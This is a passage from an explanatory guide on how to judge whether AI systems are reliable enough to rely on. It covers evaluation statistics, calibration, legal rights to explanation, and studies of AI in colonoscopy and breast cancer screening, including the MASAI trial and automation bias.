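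Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
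|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps with the program. After the program was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start, so Pedersen and colleagues found no deskilling and no lasting benefit.

Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the program than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

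The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, although the two studies measured different things. Some of the inexperienced Norwegians also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, including one who performed only 14.

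Other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady for about three years after AI was introduced, though endoscopists may improve over such a period anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

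Better explanations probably would not prevent deskilling here. When the program marks a polyp, the endoscopist can see both the mark and the polyp. The skill at risk is searching the rest of the bowel, and regular practice without the program is more likely to preserve it. Losing a skill matters less when nobody will need it again, but endoscopists need this one whenever the program is unavailable or misses something.

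### Contesting a decision and justifying it

Some losses fall on people who never used the system. For example, a bank's program might reject a woman's loan application because her file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Even if the bank can show that the program is accurate for 95% of applicants, that does not help her find out that she is one of the other 5%.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two purposes that people often confuse. *Justification* concerns whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for everyone it will affect. Experts can supply much of it by testing the model for accuracy and fairness. *Contestability* concerns a single decision, and requires giving the person affected enough information to demand that it be revoked. Huang and Grote also point out that developers and institutions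 have to show that a model is reliable, but the person contesting a decision has to find the error herself.

A track record can therefore help to justify using a system even though its individual decisions remain hard to contest. Huang and Grote cite a different view from Dishaw, who holds that justifying a decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The councillor's situation supports this view, since residents could not learn from the chatbot's record why she voted for the wall. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries more generally that people who hand over their reflection to reliable systems will become less able to meet their professional and civic duties.

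The usual proposal for people like the loan applicant is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the result. The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This could be true and still hide the mistake. It gives her what Huang and Grote call *recourse*, a way to get a better decision next time, but she would be trying to earn more to make up for a debt she doesn't have.

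Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The applicant could ask what would happen if she had no debts. If the decision changed to an approval, she would know that the bank had recorded a debt.

### What the law grants

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation allows such decisions, the people affected can generally demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

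In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

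The last kind of explanation is close to a counterfactual, so Huang and Grote's criticism applies to it too. But Article 15 also gives people access to the personal data a company holds about them. The data may be more useful to the loan applicant than the explanation, because she could recognize the false debt in it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to an explanation. It covers certain high-risk uses of AI, including many in hiring and credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even if a human made the final decision. The Act takes effect in stages,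 so anyone who wants to use this right should check whether it applies to the system yet.

These laws do little to help the people in the three running examples. The AI Act treats medical devices separately from the uses that Article 86 covers, and a radiologist normally decides whether to call a woman back. A summary or a book suggestion is usually not a decision about anyone in the legal sense. Patients and residents who want reasons will mostly have to ask the radiologist or the councillor, who can share only the reasons they have.

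### When little is lost

Hardly anyone minds that a spam filter doesn't give reasons. Its user can tell at a glance whether a message in the spam folder belongs there, and if it doesn't, she can move it back to her inbox. She doesn't want to learn to recognize thousands of fraudulent emails. As long as she checks the folder now and then, an explanation for each message would mostly waste her time.

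Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) that people in high-stakes work should be able to inspect, question and contest what a system tells them, and that adding citations is not enough. But they make a similar allowance, considering their requirements less applicable to outputs that serve only as low-stakes signals. How far the requirements apply depends on how people use the output. If an employer used a similar program to sort job applications, a rejected applicant would have no folder to check and no way to move her application back.

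## Testing whether a system is reliable enough for the case at hand

People who look through their spam folder now and then are testing the filter as they go. For most other systems, someone has to set up a test deliberately. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error.
2. Find or build a set of cases with known answers.
3. Run the system on them and measure how often it is wrong.
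4. Ask whether the case at hand resembles the cases in the set.
5. Set a rule for which outputs to check.
6. Repeat the test when the system changes.

A hospital or a council can go through all six, while a single user may manage only a rough version. Suppose the councillor's council is thinking of letting its members rely on the chatbot's summaries, and asks a clerk to find out how often the figures in them are wrong. (Omissions need a different test.)

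### Errors and cases

The clerk first has to decide whether "about 4 metres" is an error when the report has 3.8. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the *oracle*, the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred, because the oracle can miss failures or reject acceptable outputs. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 translations by language models of ordinary prose into a formal language for engineers. A translation counted as a failure if it still broke the language's rules after repeated corrections, so one that followed the rules but misstated what the engineer wanted would have passed.

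Developers who want to find faults pick hard or suspicious cases, but a tester who wants to estimate how often users will meet an error needs cases in the proportions in which users will meet them. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The clerk should therefore draw reports at random from those the council has received, rather than collect the chatbot's worst mistakes.

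### When a check is worth its cost

How low the error rate has to be depends on what a mistake would cost, so the clerk should work out the rule for checking before she marks any summaries. Let *p* be the probability that a figure is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. If the councillor doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, she pays *c* and still suffers from the errors she misses, which cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. Checking is better when *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

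*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose it takes her 5 minutes to look up a figure in the engineering report, and 600 minutes to put things right if she uses a wrong figure in a public motion. She sometimes misreads a table, so she catches only 80% of errors. She should check whenever *p*, the chance that the figure is wrong, is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 600), or about 1%. The threshold is this low because looking up a figure takes far less time than dealing with a wrong one.

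*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a more general form of the rule for chains of AI programs. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its *extra* cost is no more than the loss it prevents by catching *extra* errors. A 30-minute check with an engineer that catches 95% of errors would take the councillor 25 more minutes and catch 15 percentage points more, so it would be worthwhile only if *p* is above 25 ÷ (0.15 × 600), or about 28%.

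But if *p* is very high, she may do better to ignore the summary. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) models an easy check followed by a more demanding one, and proves that the best policy can have two thresholds. The user accepts outputs that are very likely right, rejects those that are very likely wrong, and uses the demanding check only for those in between. If that check is demanding enough, the middle range disappears. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches a similar result for readers of AI summaries, who in that case either trust the summary or ignore it.

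*AI-Augmented Research* also points out that everyone who uses the same summary gets the same error, so *L* should include other people's losses. If each of 12 councillors would lose 600 minutes to a wrong figure, *L* is 7,200 minutes and the threshold falls to 0.09%. One of them should look up the figure for everyone. If they have time for only a few checks, they should start where *p* × *d* × *L* is largest. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when every check uses the same share of a fixed budget, checking in descending order of gain makes the best use of it.

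The rule is based on averages, so it works much better for losses that are small and frequent enough to even out over time than for a missed cancer.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a clerk checks one figure from each of 300 AI summaries and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero. If each figure independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* figures are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 figures. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time.

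Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it shows how little a short test can establish about rare errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 313-prompt test. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Finding an error raises the number required. With one error, the clerk would need 473 cases to support a rate below 1%.

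The cases also have to be independent. If the clerk took 30 figures from each of 10 summaries, and the chatbot tends to get either a whole summary right or much of it wrong, she would have closer to 10 cases than 300. Ten cases without an error only support the conclusion that the error rate is below about 26%.

Arguably, 300 cases are more than the checking rule requires. The rule uses the councillor's best estimate of *p*, rather than the upper bound, which is deliberately pessimistic. If she starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, her estimate after 100 cases without an error is 1 in 102, or about 1%. That may be enough for someone who only wants to gain on average, but the stricter standard makes more sense when other people bear the loss.

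This test isn't worthwhile for one user with one document. At 5 minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours, and the councillor could read the whole report in less time. The council would recover those hours once the test had spared its members another 300 checks.

A system with a clean record on known types of error can still make a new type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies ways to bound this risk. One long-established method estimates the chance that the next case will show a new type of error by dividing the number of error types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 300 cases had turned up two such types, say one swapped unit and one invented date, the chance would be about 2 in 300.

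### What an average hides

Suppose a larger test finds that the chatbot gets 95% of figures right. The clerk then separates the figures in ordinary text from those in scanned tables:

| Figures | Share of cases | Accuracy | Loss a 5-minute check prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary text | 90% | 99% | 4.8 minutes |
| In scanned tables | 10% | 59% | 197 minutes |
| All | 100% | 95% | 24 minutes |

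Someone who knew only the average would check every figure, since 24 minutes is more than 5, but knowing both rates would let them skip nine tenths of the checks and check only the tables, where two figures in five are wrong. The average also applies only to this mix of figures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends reweighting test results to match the cases that occur in use. If half the figures in the flood report come from scanned tables, the chatbot's expected accuracy on it is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%.

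Differences this large also occur in real tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 83% of its attempts. It was right every time on questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 67% of the time on those that required five. The 67% figure comes from three attempts at each of seven questions, so it is very imprecise.

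The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately. If only 30 of the clerk's 300 clean cases were figures from scanned tables, her upper bound on the error rate for those figures is about 10%. She can only test a subgroup she has thought of, and testing all the cases together won't lead her to think of one.

### When the new case is unlike the test

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases a system is used on now. If the clerk tested the chatbot on housing and road reports, her 1% may not hold for a 90-page flood report full of hydraulic modelling. More clean cases about roads would lower the bound for road reports but not for flood reports.

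Luis Sánchez tested one such change by asking the same questions again with the relevant documents mixed in among many irrelevant ones. All six models did worse, by 4 to 18 percentage points. The sizes of these drops are uncertain, because an audit of the automatic marking found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how strict the marking was. But a developer who had tested only on relevant documents would probably have promised too much to a user whose folders also held many irrelevant ones.

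A user can often notice a shift by comparing the new input with earlier ones. It may be much longer, in another language, laid out differently or about events after the model's training. The outputs may also change. Since about a tenth of mammograms should score 10, a clinic should see roughly 100 such scores in 1,000 examinations, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 130. If the clinic gets 150 in the month after installing a new X-ray machine, it should investigate before relying on more scores. The cause might instead be a change in which women attend, but the old error rates might not hold for them either.

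For a smaller test, the councillor can read one chapter of the flood report and ask the chatbot for three figures from it. If any answer is wrong, she has good reason to stop relying on the summary. Three correct answers are very weak evidence that it is reliable, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 63%.

Some shifts don't show up in the input or the output. If the government revises its standard for flood walls, the chatbot may keep calling a wall "adequate" in summaries that look like the old ones. To catch this, the council has to keep comparing a few randomly chosen outputs with the correct answers, even after the rule no longer requires routine checks.

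### Stated confidence and declining to answer

A system that could flag its doubtful outputs would need much less testing. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. With a calibrated system, a user could use 1 minus the stated confidence as *p* in the checking rule.

Besides being calibrated, a system's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. In the clerk's test, a chatbot that attached "95% sure" to every figure would be calibrated overall, but the councillor still wouldn't know to check the scanned tables.

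In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high on hard questions and often too low on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, while their chance of being right was about 10%. Users therefore get too little warning on hard questions, where they need it most.

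ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Being wrong with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and being right with 90% confidence costs only 0.01. Someone who guessed among four options and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and one of Google's newer models had the worst score of all.

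Two models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz run by Luis Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both claimed about 98% confidence on average, but the first was right 97% of the time and the second 84%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models' assessments of their own answers become less informative on unfamiliar kinds of question. It argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they themselves are right.

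*Abstention* means declining to answer, ideally when an answer would probably be wrong. If the chatbot left out every figure from a scanned table, its error rate on the rest would drop from 5% to 1%, though the councillor would have to look up the missing tenth of the figures herself. Karnatak and colleagues want a system to also explain what the user should do about a limitation, for example by naming the table to consult. Training models to reason at length can make them worse at abstaining, according to *AbstentionBench*, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite.

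A developer can also make a system abstain by withholding answers whose confidence falls below a cut-off. The obvious method is to choose a cut-off that kept errors below a target in a test sample, but the sample's error rate may have been low by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared this method with stricter ones, which require an upper bound on the error rate to be below the target. In four of six cases, the obvious method missed its target on new items in 35% to 51% of repeated trials, while the stricter methods missed it in at most 3.8%.

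### Why asking again is a weak check

A chatbot that gives the same answer twice may still be wrong, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there. Many users test an answer by asking again because they think a chatbot that was only guessing would probably say something else the second time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 90% of figures right. When asked again, it repeats 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 figures, it will repeat 855 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so a repeated answer has a 7.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the repeat. If the second answer instead came from an independent source that was also 90% accurate, and both sources' wrong answers were spread evenly over the same three possibilities, two matching answers would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

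Experiments suggest that 70% is plausible. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of some small models' confident errors persisted when researchers sampled ten more answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

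Newer models reason before they answer, which makes them more accurate but doesn't solve this problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five sets of questions with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

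Asking a different company's model is better, but not by as much as one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common. Polling many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

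Asking again can still be worth the half minute it takes. If it exposes 30% of errors, it is worthwhile under the checking rule whenever *p* is above 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 600), or about 0.3%. The councillor learns something if the two answers differ. If they agree, the 7.6% chance of error is still far above the 1% at which she should open the report.

### Where to find a track record

Most users will start with someone else's published results. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes their tests and the results. They can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and run far more cases than an outsider could afford. But they choose which tests to run and report, and few of those tests will resemble a councillor's work.

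Published results also need careful reading because developers count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero from several developers. One from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task. One from Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three, and a "0%" without a number of cases can't be used at all. The paper deliberately selected results near zero, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

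Independent evaluators have less reason to make a product look good, and they can compare several products on the same questions. They can also keep the questions private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, so that models can't learn the answers in training. But an independent test can still be small or poorly marked, as Luis Sánchez's 41 questions show. Zhao's more basic objection applies to tests by developers and outsiders alike. A benchmark score summarizes performance on selected tasks, whereas reliability is the chance that a system will work without failure in future use, which depends on who the user is and what she asks.

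A user's own log covers the kind of case she needs to judge, but usually has too few examples. She can avoid recording only the mistakes she happens to notice by choosing outputs at random, checking them, and writing down the date, the model's version, the type of question and whether the answer was right.

A log of quick checks misses some errors, but the councillor can still use it to apply the checking rule. It records the errors she catches, whose rate is *p* × *d*, and the rule compares that same product with *c* ÷ *L*. With her numbers, *c* ÷ *L* is 5 ÷ 600, or 0.83%, so she would need about 360 clean checks to support stopping. She loses nothing by collecting them, because until then the rule may well require her to check anyway. The log doesn't show how many errors she has missed, so someone has to go over a sample more thoroughly to find out.

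### After an update

Newer versions of a chatbot are usually better on average, but they can be worse at a particular job, so an older version's record may not apply to the new one. The company may also change the model without telling anyone.

The clerk can save 50 of her cases and run them again after each update, and every month or so in between. If the chatbot gets all 50 right, that only supports an error rate below about 6%, not the earlier claim of "below 1%". But 50 cases are enough to catch a serious deterioration quickly, because if the update had raised the error rate to 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 independent cases would be only about 0.5%. Even if the chatbot passes, the members still have to either go back to looking up figures until the new version's log is long enough, or decide how much weight to give the old version's record.

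## Checking a scan: false alarms, missed cases and the person who reads the flag

A clinic can't check a mammogram as easily as the clerk could look up a figure in the engineering report. The surest test for cancer is a biopsy, and doctors normally take one only if somebody has already seen something suspicious. Clinics therefore learn a lot about their false alarms and much less about the cancers they miss.

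### What a flag is worth

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have breast cancer. Its scan has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the women with cancer, and a *specificity* of 98.5%, meaning that it leaves 98.5% of the healthy women unflagged. (This flag is harder to get than a score of 10, which about a tenth of women receive.)

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
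| Flagged | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged women who have cancer, is 48 ÷ 197 here, or about 24%. It is this low because there are so many healthy women that the 1.5% of them who are flagged outnumber the 80% of women with cancer who are flagged. People who hear "98.5% specificity" often miss this and assume that a flag is almost certainly right. A 24% chance of cancer is a good reason for further tests, but not for an operation.

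A scan's positive predictive value depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of people scanned who have the disease. If the clinic used the same scan on women referred because of a lump, and 600 in 10,000 had cancer, it would get 480 true flags and 141 false ones, a positive predictive value of 77%. In a younger group with 6 cancers in 10,000, only about 3% of flags would be right. A clinic therefore can't rely on another clinic's published positive predictive value unless its patients have a similar base rate. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but not perfectly, since a tumour large enough to feel may also be easier to see.

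For a different group, the odds of disease after a flag are the group's starting odds multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.015, or about 53. In the first example, the starting odds were 60 to 9,940, or about 1 to 166, so a flag raises them to about 53 to 166, a 24% chance of disease, as before.

An unflagged woman in the first example has a 0.12% chance of cancer, down from 0.6% before the scan.

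A scan can also make many errors of both kinds without its users realizing. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor might have noticed that most alerts were false, but she would have had no easy way to tell how many cases the program had missed.

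### Why a sample of unflagged cases says so little

A clinic can look for missed cancers by re-examining some of the unflagged women. Suppose it picks 300 of them at random, examines each thoroughly, and finds no cancer. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged women, or 98 of the 9,803, could still have it. In that case, the scan would have found only 48 out of 146 cancers, and its sensitivity would be 33%, not 80%.

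The sample is too small because missed cancers are so rare. With 12 missed cancers among 9,803 women, the clinic would have to examine about 800 women on average to find one, and a sample of 300 would contain none about 69% of the time. So a clean sample is likely if the scan has 80% sensitivity, but it doesn't rule out a much worse scan.

The estimate improves only slowly as the sample grows. To show that there were no more than 20 missed cancers, the clinic would need about 1,470 examinations in a row that found no cancer. If the true number of missed cancers were 12, the chance of such a run would be only about 16%.

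### Follow-up, known cases and a second reader

Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so a clinic with access to a cancer registry can wait and count them. This is slower, but it includes everyone screened. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 examinations at a Norwegian hospital, with 739 cancers found at screening and 208 found between screenings (interval cancers). Screening therefore found 78% of the 947 known cancers.

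An interval cancer does not always mean that someone misread the scan, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 women later diagnosed with interval cancers. The radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 82 cases and classified the other 37, about 31%, as potentially missed. Follow-up can also undercount missed cancers, because a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next screening.

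A quicker method is to *seed* the scan with known cases by mixing in old images from women who turned out to have cancer. Every seeded image tests sensitivity, whereas almost every woman in a random sample is healthy. If the program flags 240 of 300 seeded cancers, its sensitivity on cancers like these is probably between 75% and 85%. A clinic can test its radiologists the same way, if they don't know which images are old.

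Choosing the right cancers to seed is difficult. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newest version of Transpara tested gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. A clinic that seeded only cancers its own radiologists had caught would get a misleadingly high figure. If it used the Norwegian hospital's mix of the two kinds, it could expect about 83% to get the top score.

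A second reader can find some of what the first one missed, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the program finds 48 cancers, a radiologist who hasn't seen its results finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. The program found 36 of the radiologist's 45, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all cancers, there are 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60 in total. Together they found 57, so both missed about 3.

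This estimate assumes that the two readers miss cancers independently. If another 20 cancers were too faint for either reader to see, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low when the same cancers are hard for both readers to see.

The readers also have to work separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result. Any case the program scored above a set level went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This way, the program can catch a radiologist's mistake without influencing her first judgement.

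### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program, Transpara 1.7, scored the mammograms first. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

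*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) adds the final results after at least two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

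| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of a call-back | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is a strong result, but people have misreported the interval cancer findings.

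There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The trial tested *non-inferiority*, or whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI method passed. But because the interval includes no difference, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline nevertheless refers to "fewer missed cancer cases", and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of "significant decreases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

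The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful reading because the researchers could count only the cancers that came to light. The 80.5% is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), and the 73.8% is 262 ÷ (262 + 93). That makes 420 cancers in one group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the groups about the same number.

Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers. Similar cancers were probably present in the control group but hadn't yet caused symptoms, in which case AI found some of the extra ones early. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers is called *overdiagnosis*. Chance, early detection and overdiagnosis would all raise the measured sensitivity, but only early detection of dangerous cancers would help patients.

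The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. The AI group had no more of the least aggressive in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, and had more of some aggressive invasive types. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 in the comparison group to 100 in the AI group. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. If AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

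Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so a clinic that adopts screening with AI should count them separately.

MASAI tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. The software gave 3,800 women a score of 10, more than three times as many as the clinics called back for any reason. It put 655 of these women in an extra-high-risk group, and radiologists were told to call them back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of this group. As Hernström and colleagues point out, the low false-alarm rate depended on radiologists rejecting flags.

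The trial also can't show which part of the method helped. The radiologists had the scores, the marks and fewer mammograms to read, and no group had only one of these. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so a clinic with different staff or equipment would still have to test the method.

### How a flag changes what people see

*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it, can keep radiologists from catching the program's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known demonstration in breast screening. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system.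 The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one, and part of the gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. Sánchez also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than in real use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

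A newer study fills part of this gap. Ten radiologists from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 mammogram cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time on these images and looked at fewer places when using the AI. So a missing flag can mislead radiologists, as a wrong one can. If these rates applied to the 12 cancers the scan missed in the earlier example, a radiologist working alone would find 8 or 9 of them, and one using the AI would find about 5. The study was small and included far more AI errors than usual, so the real effect may well be smaller.

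Experience seems to help people reject wrong AI advice, but perhaps not equally in every task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior trainees scored about 90% either way. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the descriptions already told the trainees what was on the scan. Bad advice is probably harder to reject when it concerns a faint shadow that radiologists have to find themselves.

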